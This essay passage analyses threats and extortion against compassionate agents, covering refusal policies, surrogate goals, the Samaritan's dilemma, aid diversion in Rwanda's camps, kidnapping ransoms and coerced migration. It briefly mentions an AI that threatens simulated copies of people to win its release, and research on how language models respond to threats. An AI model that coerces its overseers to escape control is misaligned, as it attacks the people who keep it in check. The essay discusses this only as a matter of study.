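Refusing threats works equally well for the self-regarding and suffering-focused targets when the threat is against their own resources. When the threat is to create victims, the self-regarding target loses nothing by refusing, but for the suffering-focused target refusing is five times as bad as giving in. A classical utilitarian would be in the same position as the suffering-focused target if each unit of resources it spent did as much good as sparing one person from agony.

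The threatener can also increase the expected loss from refusing by threatening to create more victims. With 10,000 victims, the suffering-focused target does better by refusing only if q is below 0.1 per cent. The self-regarding target can't lose more than 100 units, so its threshold for a demand of 10 units never falls below 10 per cent.

Paying costs more if it attracts further threats. If the first payment led to four more demands for 10 units each, paying them all would bring the total cost to 50 units, and the suffering-focused target's threshold for the original threat would rise from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. The target would then be indifferent between refusing and paying at the value of q in the table. A refusal policy can therefore still be the better choice for an agent with these values, but it has to deter threateners much more reliably.

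This makes the policy less credible. A threatener who knows that the target would lose 1,000 units by refusing and 10 by paying has good reason to suspect that the target will abandon its policy when a real threat arrives. The threatener may then test the policy, perhaps by creating some of the victims and waiting for a response. Such tests raise q, which makes refusing even less attractive. The target could escape this by making its commitment irreversible, but it could not then pay even if it discovered that it had badly underestimated q.

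Some targets could reduce their losses by refusing most of the time instead of always. If Bob pays 30 per cent of the time, at random, Alice loses $50 on average by threatening him. If she threatens him anyway, his expected loss is $7,300, compared with $10,000 if he always refuses. Giving in occasionally helps much less when victims take few resources to create. A threatener who needs 1 unit to create them and demands 10 profits on average if the target gives in more than one time in eleven.

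Other ways of strengthening a refusal policy also depend on the target's values. One contributor to the 2010 discussion suggested a defence much like Dr. Evil's brains in vats. People who fear they might be copies inside an AI's simulation could resolve to later create many more copies in the same situation, and to give blissful lives to the copies that refuse to release the AI. The contributor noted that this wouldn't work for negative utilitarians, because they think torture is so much worse than bliss is good.

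### Redirecting threats with surrogate goals

Baumann proposes that an agent keep its original concerns and add a harmless one, called a surrogate goal, for threateners to target instead. In his example, the agent comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If threateners find the sphere as useful a threat as torture, they can threaten to make one instead, and nobody suffers if the agent refuses. This reduces the harm from executed threats, but the agent may still hand over just as many resources as before. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal, unlike a commitment never to give in, doesn't make the threatener worse off, so there is less reason to punish an agent for adopting one. They also tested how closely language models' responses to threats against a surrogate goal matched their responses to ordinary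 threats. The match was much closer when the researchers fine-tuned the models, or had them translate the threat into an ordinary one before answering, than when they simply instructed the models to adopt the goal. A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes the agent cares about it. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann 2019) shows that if threateners are less sure about this than about the original goal, the agent may have to make the surrogate a considerably more tempting target, and would then lose more resources to extortion than before.

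## The Samaritan's dilemma and the manipulation of humanitarian aid

A compassionate agent can lose resources even when nobody threatens it. People who can count on someone's help have less reason to help themselves, and the helper may notice this and still be unable to stop helping. The economist James Buchanan described this problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. Humanitarian agencies face it on a much larger scale. Because they exist to relieve suffering, their experience is some of the best evidence on how others treat agents with that aim.

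### Buchanan's two games

In Buchanan's game, a Samaritan chooses whether to help a man in need, and the man chooses whether to work. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* gives the rankings for what Buchanan called the active version. The Samaritan's rank comes first in each cell.

| Active version | He works | He doesn't work |
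|---|---|---|
| She helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| She doesn't help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the man works, the Samaritan gets 4 by helping and 2 by not helping. If he doesn't work, she gets 3 by helping and 1 by not helping. She therefore helps whether or not he works. He knows this and would rather be helped without working, so he doesn't work. The result is the same whoever chooses first.

In the passive version, the Samaritan would rather not help a man who is already working, but she will help if he isn't. These rankings fit that description:

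| Passive version | He works | He doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| She doesn't help | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

This game has two stable outcomes. Either the potential recipient works and the Samaritan doesn't help, or she helps and he doesn't work. The game has the same structure as Chicken, so whoever commits first gets the outcome they prefer. If he has already quit his job, she does better to help him, and if she has already given her money to others, he does better to work.

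The Samaritan could escape the active version by helping only if the man works. He would then choose between a rank of 3 for working and 1 for not working, so he would work, and she would get her best outcome. But if he tested her by refusing to work, she would have to let him go without help, which is her worst outcome. According to an essay in ProMarket, Buchanan called the willingness to do this "strategic courage" and thought modern people had become too soft to show it.

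If we treat the ranks as quantities, refusing a man who doesn't work loses the Samaritan 2 units in that round, because she gets 1 instead of 3. Each later round in which he works gains her 1 unit, so she breaks even after two. If she is more compassionate, and seeing him go without is worth −9 to her instead of 1, refusing once loses her 12 units, and she needs 12 rounds in which he works to break even. In *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, Dughera and Marciano use a formal model to reach the same conclusion, that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to hold firm.

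They also show that altruism alone doesn't create the dilemma; the Samaritan must also dislike helping someone who makes no effort in return. If she cared only about whether the man was hungry, she would be content to feed him forever. A suffering-focused agent might not mind idleness itself, but it would usually object to giving food to someone who could feed himself while others starved.

### Exploitation without a threat

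In the active version, the man doesn't have to threaten anyone. Given her own preferences, the Samaritan does best by helping him, so he would gain nothing by announcing that he won't work. She responds the same way if he is ill or can't find a job, and he may not realise that he is exploiting her.

The passive version is closer to extortion. Suppose the man would normally work without help but says he will stop working unless the Samaritan supports him. This meets all four of Armstrong's conditions for extortion. The only difference from Alice's button is that he threatens to harm himself.

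A refusal policy is harder to apply to the Samaritan's dilemma than to extortion. A target of extortion can resolve never to give in to threats, but a Samaritan who resolves never to help anyone who might be exploiting her will turn away many people who aren't. Poverty and disease also already cause the harm she would have to accept, so an opponent doesn't have to make any effort to cause it.

### How altruists lose to people they love

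Economists developed the same idea in models of families. Lindbeck and Weibull's *Altruism and Time Consistency* (1988) shows how, when two parties' concerns overlap, as with relatives or a welfare office and its client, one can exploit the other's concern by presenting them with a fait accompli.

Suppose a man has 10 units to live on for two years, and his sister won't let him live on less than 4 in either year. His wellbeing each year is the logarithm of what he spends. Without her help, he would spend 5 units a year. Knowing she will help, he spends all 10 in the first year and lets her give him 4 in the second.

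Both would prefer that she give him 3 units and he spend 6.5 each year. She would save a unit, and he would be slightly better off because his spending would be more even. But if she gives him the 3 units at the start, he can spend all 13 in the first year and then collect another 4 from her. Her concern for him therefore leaves both worse off than they could be.

Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, add that an altruist may do something undesirable to discourage later exploitation. Suppose the sister has 6 units to spare and spends 4 of them on a holiday. Her brother can then expect at most 2 units from her, so he saves 2 of his own. The holiday is worthwhile for her if she values it at more than 2 units, even though it costs 4. Bernheim and Stark also point out that altruists struggle to enforce agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish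 people who break them. The same reluctance makes their counter-threats hard to believe.

Dijkstra (2006), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, asks when an altruist should act first and when she should wait. An altruist who acts last can get her best outcome only if the selfish person can't manipulate the "price" of his own welfare, meaning how much she must give up to improve it. The brother manipulates this price by spending everything in the first year, so that each unit he receives in the second does a great deal of good.

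A government can attract aid by letting the people of a province go hungry. Each sack of grain sent there will then save more lives than one sent elsewhere, so an agency that always sends food where it does the most good will send it to that province, and the government can spend its own money on something else. Agencies that allocate aid carefully may be easier to manipulate in this way than those that allocate it by habit.

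### Taxing, diverting, blocking and staging

Armed groups and governments can profit from aid without causing the suffering that attracts it. They can charge agencies for permits, escorts and passage through checkpoints, or tax the people who receive the aid. In 2023, Reuters reported that a UN investigation in Somalia had found that powerful local people were forcing displaced families to hand over up to half of their cash aid. Families that refused risked eviction, arrest or removal from the list of recipients.

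The threats in Somalia were ordinary threats against what the families had. The extortionists made no demands of the agencies or their donors. Donors funded the aid out of compassion, but the families who gave in to extortion did so out of self-interest, to protect their homes and rations.

Leaders can also use suffering to win attention and recognition. During the Nigerian civil war of 1967–1970, the breakaway state of Biafra used a public relations firm in Geneva to publicise its famine. Biafra's leaders also rejected a land route for relief supplies, partly because they feared that it would help the Nigerian army. Because both the hunger and this military concern were real, it was hard for outsiders to judge how far the leaders were exploiting the famine.

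In 2025, Israel openly used access to aid as leverage against Hamas. On 2 March, it stopped all goods from entering Gaza. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office said it did so because Hamas had refused a US proposal to extend a ceasefire, and warned of further consequences if Hamas continued to refuse. In April, Defence Minister Israel Katz described blocking aid as one of the main levers of pressure on Hamas. Israel also said that Hamas was seizing supplies, while UN officials said they had seen no evidence of this on a large scale. The dispute affects whether the blockade counts as extortion, because the definition excludes actions that benefit the threatener in themselves.

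Hamas released one Israeli-American hostage during the blockade, after talks with the United States, but it did not accept the proposal. Israel let limited supplies in again on 19 May. Netanyahu explained that some of Israel's strongest supporters, including US senators, had warned him they could not continue their support if images of mass hunger emerged. Harming third parties puts pressure on everyone who cares about them, including the threatener's own allies, so a threatener that depends on compassionate allies may have to stop before its target gives in.

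### The Rwandan camps in Zaire

The best-known case of aid manipulation followed the 1994 Rwandan genocide, in which Hutu extremists murdered between 500,000 and a million Tutsi and moderate Hutus. As Tutsi-led rebels won the war, about a million Hutu refugees crossed into Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, within a few days, and more fled to Tanzania and Burundi. Many feared reprisals, while others followed their leaders' propaganda or left under threat.

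Aid organisations arrived in July to fight a cholera epidemic in Zaire. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) says that once the epidemic was under control, its volunteers found that the people responsible for the Rwandan genocide were running the refugee camps. MSF-CRASH's *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* describes how these leaders turned the camps into rear bases for the reconquest of Rwanda. They diverted large amounts of aid and used violence and propaganda to stop refugees from going home.

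The leaders could easily divert food because they controlled its distribution. Officials who had governed the refugees in Rwanda often handed out rations to them in the camps. These officials could exaggerate how many people they represented to get extra food, which they could sell or give to soldiers. The leaders also had good reason to keep people in the camps, since each refugee who went home reduced the supplies they could claim and the population they could govern.

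The camps also benefited Zaire's president, Mobutu Sese Seko. Western governments had kept their distance from him, but they now needed his cooperation to reach the refugees. He gained diplomatic standing without having to threaten to expel them.

In November 1994, MSF's *Breaking the cycle* warned that the situation could not continue and that relief organisations might have to stop work. The charity's national sections were all appalled by the camps but disagreed about what to do. The French section withdrew, while others stayed longer and tried to change things. The International Rescue Committee, an American charity, also pulled out of camps in Zaire.

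Those who left argued that their aid was strengthening people who had committed genocide and were preparing to attack again. The French section gave a further reason for leaving the camps in Tanzania. According to The Moscow Times' *Charity Quits Camps*, Fiona Terry, the section's coordinator there, said that 2 to 4 per cent of the refugees were malnourished, compared with about 7 per cent of Tanzanians. By that measure, the agency could relieve more hunger by helping the refugees' neighbours.

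Terry later wrote *Condemned to Repeat?* (2002), a book on how aid can prolong the suffering it is meant to relieve. Its four case studies cover refugee camps for Rwandans in Zaire, Afghans in Pakistan, Cambodians in Thailand, and Nicaraguans and Salvadorans in Honduras. Fighters used the camps in several of these places, so unusually ruthless leaders do not fully explain the problem in Zaire.

### Whether to stay or leave

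Someone who wanted only to prevent suffering could have supported either decision. Suppose an agency prevents 100 deaths a month in a camp, but commanders take some of its supplies, which raises the chance of a later massacre of 50,000 people. Staying and leaving are equally good if each month of aid raises that chance by 0.2 percentage points (100 / 50,000). As with retaliation, caring more about the harm doesn't change the threshold.

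The agency might expect others to replace nine-tenths of its work. Leaving would then result in only 10 additional deaths a month, but it would also prevent only a tenth of the diversion, so the threshold stays at 0.2 percentage points. An agency that guards its supplies unusually well has a stronger reason to stay, because its replacements might let commanders take more.

These calculations require estimates that nobody in the camps could make with confidence. The deaths from withdrawal would be immediate and visible, while those from staying depended on a future war. An agency that gave more weight to the deaths it could see would tend to stay, and the leaders could benefit from this without knowing anything about its moral views.

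In late 1996, the Rwandan army and its Zairian rebel allies attacked and broke up the camps. Hundreds of thousands of refugees returned to Rwanda, while others fled west through Zaire, where many died of hunger and disease or were killed by soldiers. Supporters of withdrawal can argue that this shows the danger of letting armed camps persist, while opponents can reply that the departure of a few agencies did not prevent it.

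### Does aid cause conflict?

The Zaire case shows that armed groups can use aid, but it is hard to tell how much violence aid causes, because agencies go to places that are already violent. Nunn and Qian (2014), in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, tried to isolate aid's effect on violence by using changes in American wheat harvests. After a large harvest, the US government has more surplus wheat to give away the following year, so countries that regularly receive American food aid should receive more of it, for reasons unrelated to events in those countries.

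The method compares regular recipients with occasional ones after large and small harvests. Suppose that after a large harvest, aid to regular recipients rises by 20,000 tonnes more than aid to occasional recipients, and the regular recipients' chance of conflict rises by 6 percentage points more. Dividing 6 by 20 gives an effect of 0.3 percentage points per 1,000 tonnes. *The Perils of Panel IV Estimation* (Christian and Barrett 2021) reports that Nunn and Qian found an effect of this size in data covering 125 countries over 36 years.

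Nunn and Qian found that food aid made civil conflicts more common and longer, but they found no robust effect on whether new ones began or on wars between countries. This would make sense if fighters steal the food to keep fighting. Jackson (2014) notes in *Is Food Aid Helpful or Harmful in Conflict-Affected Areas?* that critics of food aid have long complained that armed groups steal it.

Christian and Barrett think the method can't support this conclusion. Harvests and wars both follow long cycles, and two unrelated cycles can easily rise and fall together over a few decades. If civil wars became more common among regular recipients during a period of large American harvests, the method would count the wars as an effect of food aid even if something else had caused them. In *Revisiting the effect of food aid on conflict*, they reshuffled the data and ran simulations, and found that the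 method could produce a positive result even when aid had no effect or reduced conflict. Their later version, *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation* (2024), adds that controlling for what happens to all countries in a given year doesn't always solve the problem.

This criticism removes much of the support for the 0.3 figure, but it doesn't show that food aid is harmless. Even if the figure were right, we would learn little from it about compassionate donors, since the method is designed to isolate aid that arrives because of American harvests and not because anyone has responded to suffering. It could show that food helps armed groups fight, but not that they obtain more of it from donors who care more.

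*Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Johnston and Felter, 2014) used a more convincing design to study a development programme in the Philippines. Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province were eligible. Municipalities just above and just below the cut-off should have been very similar in other respects, so a sudden difference in violence between them was probably due to the programme. Those that barely qualified had far more conflict casualties than those that barely missed out.

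Insurgents started most of the additional violence while officials were still preparing the programme. *Aid Under Fire* (2012), an earlier version of the paper, suggested that the insurgents might have wanted either to seize the programme's resources or to stop the programme. The published version favours the second explanation, on the grounds that a successful programme would have weakened support for the insurgency.

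A group that wants a project to fail isn't exploiting the donor's compassion. It would also attack a project that the government had funded purely to win votes, and paying it more wouldn't satisfy it. The form of aid also seems to matter. The same three researchers later found that cash payments to poor families in the Philippines reduced conflict, perhaps because insurgents had fewer opportunities to disrupt the payments. The evidence therefore gives more support to the claim that aid can attract violence than to the claim that compassionate donors are easy to extort.

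### Conditions, withdrawal and shared rules

Agencies can protect themselves by attaching conditions to aid, but those who control the aid may only appear to meet them. A year after the genocide, MSF's *Deadlock in the Rwandan Refugee Crisis* reported that former Rwandan officials had improved the camps' public image so that aid would continue, but MSF considered the changes cosmetic. Demands for better behaviour had given the leaders a reason to appear reformed, and inspectors who could leave whenever they felt unsafe were easy to mislead.

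Enforcing a condition also hurts the civilians the aid is meant to help. Suppose a commander takes 10 of every 100 units of food that enter an area. If the agency suspends deliveries, he loses 10 units and the civilians lose 90. He may also have other sources of food that the civilians lack. A suspension will change his behaviour only if he needs those 10 units or cares more about the civilians than is usual among people who steal their food.

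The European Union responded to the UN investigation by temporarily suspending funding for the World Food Programme in Somalia. The suspension gave officials a reason to reduce theft, but it also risked cutting supplies to families who were already losing half their aid.

Pressure can work when those who profit from a rule also control it. In 2020, the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, dropped a proposed 2 per cent levy on aid after donors threatened to reduce their aid. The Houthis could end the dispute by withdrawing one demand, and they would have lost a great deal if the donors had left. Stopping hundreds of local officials from taking small shares would have been much harder.

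Buchanan suggested that a Samaritan could delegate the decision to an agent instructed to follow a strategy chosen in advance. Schmidtchen, in *To Help or not to Help*, compared this with two alternatives, including punishing the recipient in a repeated game, and concluded that only delegation works. An agent who must follow a rule can refuse people the donor could not turn away. But if the donor can overrule the agent, a photograph of a starving child may be enough to make the donor do so, which would restore the original dilemma.

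Charities can also adopt rules together. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* describes an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s and argues that its private rules reduced the problem. Such rules stop recipients from moving to a more lenient charity. In Zaire, by contrast, agencies that left could not prevent others from taking their place.

After fighters looted aid organisations in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, in 1996, several agencies agreed to limit their work to lifesaving aid and to bring in as few vehicles and other valuables as possible. The agreement left less to steal without requiring the agencies to abandon people who would otherwise die. However, Liberians who needed seeds, schools or help rebuilding their homes had to wait.

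Changing the type of aid may sometimes harm recipients less. Sescon argues that the Samaritan's dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's own effort. In his example, a farmer who works four hours a day might work only two if given more than enough food to cover his shortfall, but eight if given training and equipment he can use on spare land. In data on Philippine households, Sescon found that gifts and remittances were generally associated with less work, but with more work among people who already worked long hours. But refugees without land can't use farm equipment, and soldiers can steal it.

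## Ransom and coerced migration as tests of who is targeted

Armed groups that profit from aid seldom need to make explicit demands, but kidnappers do, and so do governments that threaten to send refugees across a border unless another state gives them something. Researchers have counted both kinds of threat, so we can ask whether targets that care more receive more threats and concede more. The counts don't measure compassion directly. Studies of kidnapping compare governments that pay with governments that refuse, and the main study of coerced migration looks at which kinds of state receive threats and give in.

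### How the United States came to refuse

In September 1969, urban guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the US ambassador and demanded the release of 15 prisoners. The government released them. Over the next 15 months, guerrillas seized the Japanese consul general and the German and Swiss ambassadors. The government released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss.

The United States at first left such decisions to the host country. In March 1973, the group Black September took two US diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told reporters that the government would not give in to blackmail. Hours later, the group killed both Americans and a Belgian official. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins 2018), a paper for the research organisation RAND, reports that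 this refusal, which Nixon gave in answer to one question, became general policy.

The policy binds only the US government. Families and companies may pay, and other governments have often made concessions to free Americans. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration broke the policy by secretly selling arms to Iran in return for help freeing hostages in Lebanon. Kidnappers therefore have good reason to think that holding an American may bring them something.

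### Do concessions bring more kidnappings?

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compares three groups of countries: the United States and United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries with a reputation for paying, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The last two groups overlap. The paper's model treats kidnappings as rare events whose underlying rate can shift over time, and it estimates both the dates of those shifts and the effect of kidnappers' earlier successes in negotiations.

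Jenkins reports how often kidnappers won concessions, whoever made them.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Countries reputed to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Countries reputed to pay ransoms and those reputed to refuse differ less than their reputations imply. After 2001, kidnappers won some concession in about one in nine cases involving American hostages and one in four involving hostages from countries reputed to pay.

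Brandt and colleagues estimate that successful negotiations increased kidnappings by 64 to 87 per cent in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and by 26 to 57 per cent over the whole period from 1978 to 2013. An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), also found that past concessions did more to produce later kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did. Sandler describes paying as "trading one for one", because each hostage a government buys back leads to roughly one more abduction.

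These percentages estimate how much concessions add to a group's own kidnapping rate. The university's announcement, Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, instead presents them as a comparison between countries, stating that those that negotiated faced up to 87 per cent more kidnappings than those that didn't. The same announcement gives the United States the highest total of any country, with 84 victims since 2001, but Sandler claims that this total would have been much higher if the United States had paid.

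### Why the counts by nationality look different

Jenkins finds little evidence that refusing to pay ransoms deters kidnappers. The US and British governments have the clearest policies of refusing, but their citizens head the list of targets in the database he uses. Between 1970 and 2016, kidnappers took 356 US nationals. They targeted Britons in 149 cases, French citizens in 143 and Germans in 108.

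These totals don't account for how many people from each country were in danger. If five times as many Americans as French people were living in or travelling through risky places, each American would have been half as likely to be kidnapped as each French person. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Kidnappings of Americans fell from 118 in the 1990s to 48 in the following decade, around the time the United States began to refuse more consistently. But Colombian kidnappers, who mostly wanted cash, dominated the earlier figures, and the decline may have had more to do with them than with American policy.

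Sandler's result could therefore be true even though Americans are the most frequent victims, but two other studies that Jenkins discusses count against it. In a 2015 West Point study, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton found no discernible rise in kidnappings of French citizens despite France's reputation for paying ransoms. In 2017, researchers at the think tank New America examined the cases of 1,185 Western hostages and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

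One possible explanation is that kidnappers often seize whoever is available. In some countries, criminal gangs sell their hostages to terrorist groups, which learn a victim's nationality only after the kidnapping. If a French ransom encourages a gang to kidnap more foreigners of all nationalities, some of the additional victims will be American. Comparing victims by nationality would then miss much of the harm done by paying, and much of the benefit of refusing would go to other countries' citizens.

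Secrecy is another problem, because governments deny paying and some kidnappers believe that reported rescues or escapes were disguised deals. When a Syrian affiliate of al-Qaeda released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis in 2014, after Qatar negotiated with it, everyone involved denied that anyone had paid a ransom. A refusal policy deters only kidnappers who know about it and believe it, and researchers can't easily tell which governments actually refuse.

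Many kidnappers also want things they can get even if their demands are refused, such as publicity, a shield against bombing, or an excuse to kill a hostage and blame a heartless government. A group that gains recruits by killing hostages benefits from carrying out its threat, so it is not purely an extortionist in the sense defined at the start.

Argentina in the 1970s offers clearer evidence that threateners move towards targets that pay. When the government took a hard line, guerrillas turned to companies, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The companies had money and felt an obligation to their employees, but they didn't necessarily care more about suffering than the government did. They may have had less reason to worry about encouraging the next kidnapping.

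Paying ransoms also seems to affect the number of kidnappings less than catching the kidnappers does. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, yet such kidnappings are uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Brazil's guerrillas won every negotiation over a kidnapped diplomat, but the government followed each deal with mass arrests. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined both in Brazil, which made concessions, and in Uruguay, which didn't. Both governments used brutal methods, which Jenkins does not endorse.

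### What refusing means for the hostage

Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages, compared with 12 per cent of other Western hostages. The figure for Britons was 32 per cent. The New America study reports that jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union but only one in four Americans, and that more French hostages died after France moved towards refusing concessions in 2010. Jenkins thinks refusal only partly explains the American figures, because jihadists were also taking revenge on a country that was fighting them.

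Suppose, though, that the whole difference between 47 and 12 per cent results from refusing to pay. Let r be the average number of further kidnappings that each ransom causes, and suppose the government pays for those hostages too. One kidnapping then becomes an average of 1 / (1 − r) kidnappings, and 12 per cent of the hostages die, so paying leads to 0.12 / (1 − r) deaths, compared with 0.47 if the government refuses at the start. The two death tolls are equal when r is about 0.74.

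If each ransom causes half a kidnapping, paying leads to 0.24 deaths and saves lives. If each ransom causes one kidnapping, as Sandler suggests, the chain of kidnappings never ends and refusing is better. Fewer kidnappings per ransom would be enough to make refusing better if hostility accounts for part of the difference in death rates, or if kidnappers spend the ransom on weapons.

A government that wanted only to save lives could therefore adopt either policy, depending on its estimate of r. This makes it hard to test the claim about values with ransom data, because a government that refuses to pay may care as much about hostages as one that pays. The evidence somewhat supports the idea that a reputation for conceding attracts threats, but we can't use it to determine whether compassion causes governments to concede.

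### Counting coerced migrations

Kelly Greenhill, a political scientist at Tufts University, has studied threats in which compassion seems to play a more direct part. In her book *Weapons of Mass Migration*, and in Greenhill (2010), in *Weapons of Mass Migration*, an article drawn from it, she examines states and other groups that create, manipulate or merely threaten refugee flows to win concessions. In an interview, Journal of International Affairs' *Actors in Forced Migration* (2015), she distinguishes three kinds of coercer:

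- **Generators** create or threaten the flow themselves. In 1980, Fidel Castro's Mariel boatlift sent 125,000 Cubans to the United States.
- **Agents provocateurs** provoke someone else into creating it. The Kosovo Liberation Army attacked Serbian police, knowing that Serbian forces would respond brutally and drive people out.
- **Opportunists** exploit a flow that already exists, for example by threatening to close a border to refugees unless other countries pay.

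Greenhill identified at least 56 attempts between 1951 and 2006, or about one a year. E-International Relations (2023), summarising her book in an interview with her, reported that coercers achieved virtually all their goals in 57 per cent of these attempts and at least some in nearly 75 per cent. According to Tran (2026), in *Book Review*, partial success means that the target changed a policy, reversed an action or made some other concession. Adamson and Greenhill (2025), in *Geopolitical Uses of Organised Forced Migration*, count 100 or more attempts since 1951, including some older cases that Greenhill had missed. The success rates apply only to the original 56.

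These rates are very high for threats against stronger opponents, but Greenhill warns that coercers may succeed so often because they threaten only targets they consider highly vulnerable. Suppose that, of 100 governments, 20 would give in to 75 per cent of threats and the other 80 to 10 per cent. Coercers who threatened only the first 20 would succeed 75 per cent of the time, while coercers who chose targets at random would succeed 23 per cent of the time.

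### Compassion and the reluctance to admit refugees

Greenhill finds that coercers appear to have targeted democracies most often and most successfully. Part of the reason may be that many democracies are rich, and it is easier to send people somewhere they already want to go. Her own explanation is that liberal democracies have promised to protect people who flee persecution, but some of their citizens don't want to bear the burden. A coercer can either overwhelm a country's capacity to take people in or exploit this disagreement, which Greenhill calls "swamping" and "agitating" respectively.

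A government that has made such promises and then turns refugees away faces what Greenhill calls "hypocrisy costs", the damage to its reputation when its conduct contradicts its professed values. In the mid-1980s, East Germany tried to coerce West Germany with migrants flown in from South and Southeast Asia. A Western observer said at the time that angry reactions to the newcomers made it possible to portray West Germany as racist and as violating its own constitution.

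The leverage depends on the country's reluctance to admit refugees as well as on its reluctance to turn them away, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that humane values give threateners leverage. Suppose a coercer will certainly send a group of refugees unless the target makes a concession. The target can admit them or turn them back. Each option would leave it worse off by some amount, measured in the same units as the concession, and it will concede no more than the smaller amount.

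| Target | Cost of admitting them | Cost of turning them back | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Divided | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Welcoming | 5 | 100 | 5 |

The welcoming country cares most about the refugees, yet it concedes no more than the hostile one. Greenhill herself observes that a target can greatly weaken the threat by absorbing everyone. In testimony to the US Congress, Banulescu-Bogdan (2026) argued that Europe did something similar, preventing Russia from exploiting the flight of Ukrainians by giving them legal status while controlling its borders.

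Compassion could still lead a welcoming state to make a concession to prevent an expulsion, because being driven from home is a harm even if another country offers shelter. But migration threats are a poor model of threats to create new victims, because a state can protect people who reach its border, whereas an altruist can't rescue simulated victims on a threatener's computer.

Much of the pressure on governments comes from voters who don't want the refugees. Sandven (2026), in *Migration Blackmail and the Reasonable Policymaker*, argues that the costs blackmailers threaten to impose are essentially citizens' own attitudes. Greenhill thinks that the migrants' identity matters far more than their number, and that coercers know this. In 2010, the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi demanded more than €4 billion from the European Union to "stop Europe from turning black", appealing to Europeans'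 prejudice rather than their concern for Africans.

Greenhill also calls hypocrisy costs "neither necessary nor sufficient" for this kind of coercion to work. Tran describes how fear of a North Korean refugee surge gave Pyongyang leverage over China, which has no liberal reputation to protect. Greenhill now thinks hypocrisy costs matter much less in many cases, because governments are more willing to ignore their obligations to refugees. Coercers have responded by relying more on other kinds of pressure.

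### Recent cases and a later test

In spring 2021, Moroccan officials let more than 8,000 people cross into the Spanish enclave of Ceuta over two days. Greenhill says they wanted to punish Spain and change its policy towards the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara. Later that year, Belarus brought migrants to Minsk and let them cross into Poland, Lithuania and Latvia, apparently in part to punish the European Union for sanctions.

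A few thousand people at most, mainly from the Middle East and South Asia, arrived at Finland's border from Russia in 2023 and 2024. In *Dr. Kelly Greenhill on the Weaponization of Migration* (Nahabedian, 2025), Greenhill says this was far too few to destabilise Finland, but that it implied Russia could send more. Finland responded with legal and logistical measures to show that it was ready to stop further arrivals.

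The same interview includes a case with an uncertain baseline. Pakistan said it would deport about three million Afghan refugees, partly to make other countries keep their promises to resettle many of them, and gave those countries several months to act. Pakistan was offering to change its plans if it would have deported the refugees anyway for domestic reasons, but making a threat if it announced the deportations only to put pressure on others. Greenhill thinks both motives may have been present.

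Governments may also have a reason to exaggerate migration blackmail. Ancite-Jepifanova (2026) argues in *Migration Blackmail and Instrumentalisation as Justifications for Deterrence and Exclusion* that supposed blackmail often places no significant burden on the target, and notes that far fewer people arrived through Belarus than across the Mediterranean. Greenhill has also criticised politicians who justify harsh and possibly illegal border policies by accusing adversaries of weaponising migration. Such accusations could make democracies seem to be targeted more often than they are.

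*Coercive engineered migrations and environmental stress* (Böhmelt, 2025) tested a different source of vulnerability, a target's inability to cope. Using data on outcomes since the 1950s, and correcting for coercers' non-random choice of targets, Böhmelt found that coercion was more likely to succeed when a politically unstable target was also suffering environmental disasters. This supports the idea that coercers benefit from a target's inability to cope. The study doesn't test whether more compassionate governments concede more.

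A government that pays another country to hold migrants can become vulnerable to extortion, because that country can later threaten to release them unless it receives more. It may also want the government to keep quiet about its conduct. Greenhill says criticism of Rwanda's support for insurgents in the Democratic Republic of Congo fell sharply while Britain was negotiating to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. The Migration Policy Centre's *Agency, Rights, and Security in ‘Migration Blackmail’* (2026) discusses the argument that target states are partly liable for blackmail because they bar regular migration routes and leave border control to others.

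### Threats that leave no record

If a potential threatener expects a refusal and so makes no threat, there is nothing to record. Greenhill similarly notes that politicians who prepare their countries to receive refugees get little credit if this deters a coercer, because it is hard to prove that they prevented anything. A government that gives in to a private threat may also leave no record. Since the known cases may omit both successful deterrence and successful extortion, we can't tell whether they overstate or understate how often threats work.

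The records are better evidence of what happens after a concession. Castro used migration against the United States three times, and Gaddafi returned with new demands after European governments had negotiated with him. As in Brazil, conceding once didn't end the threats. But a government that conceded once was probably more vulnerable to begin with, so some of the later threats might have come anyway.

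Governments also can't bind themselves as firmly as agents in thought experiments. A president who promises never to pay may come under public pressure from a hostage's family, or lose office to someone with a different policy. An agent that could commit irrevocably, and prove it, might deter threats that the United States can't. But it couldn't change course if threateners took hostages for publicity rather than ransom.

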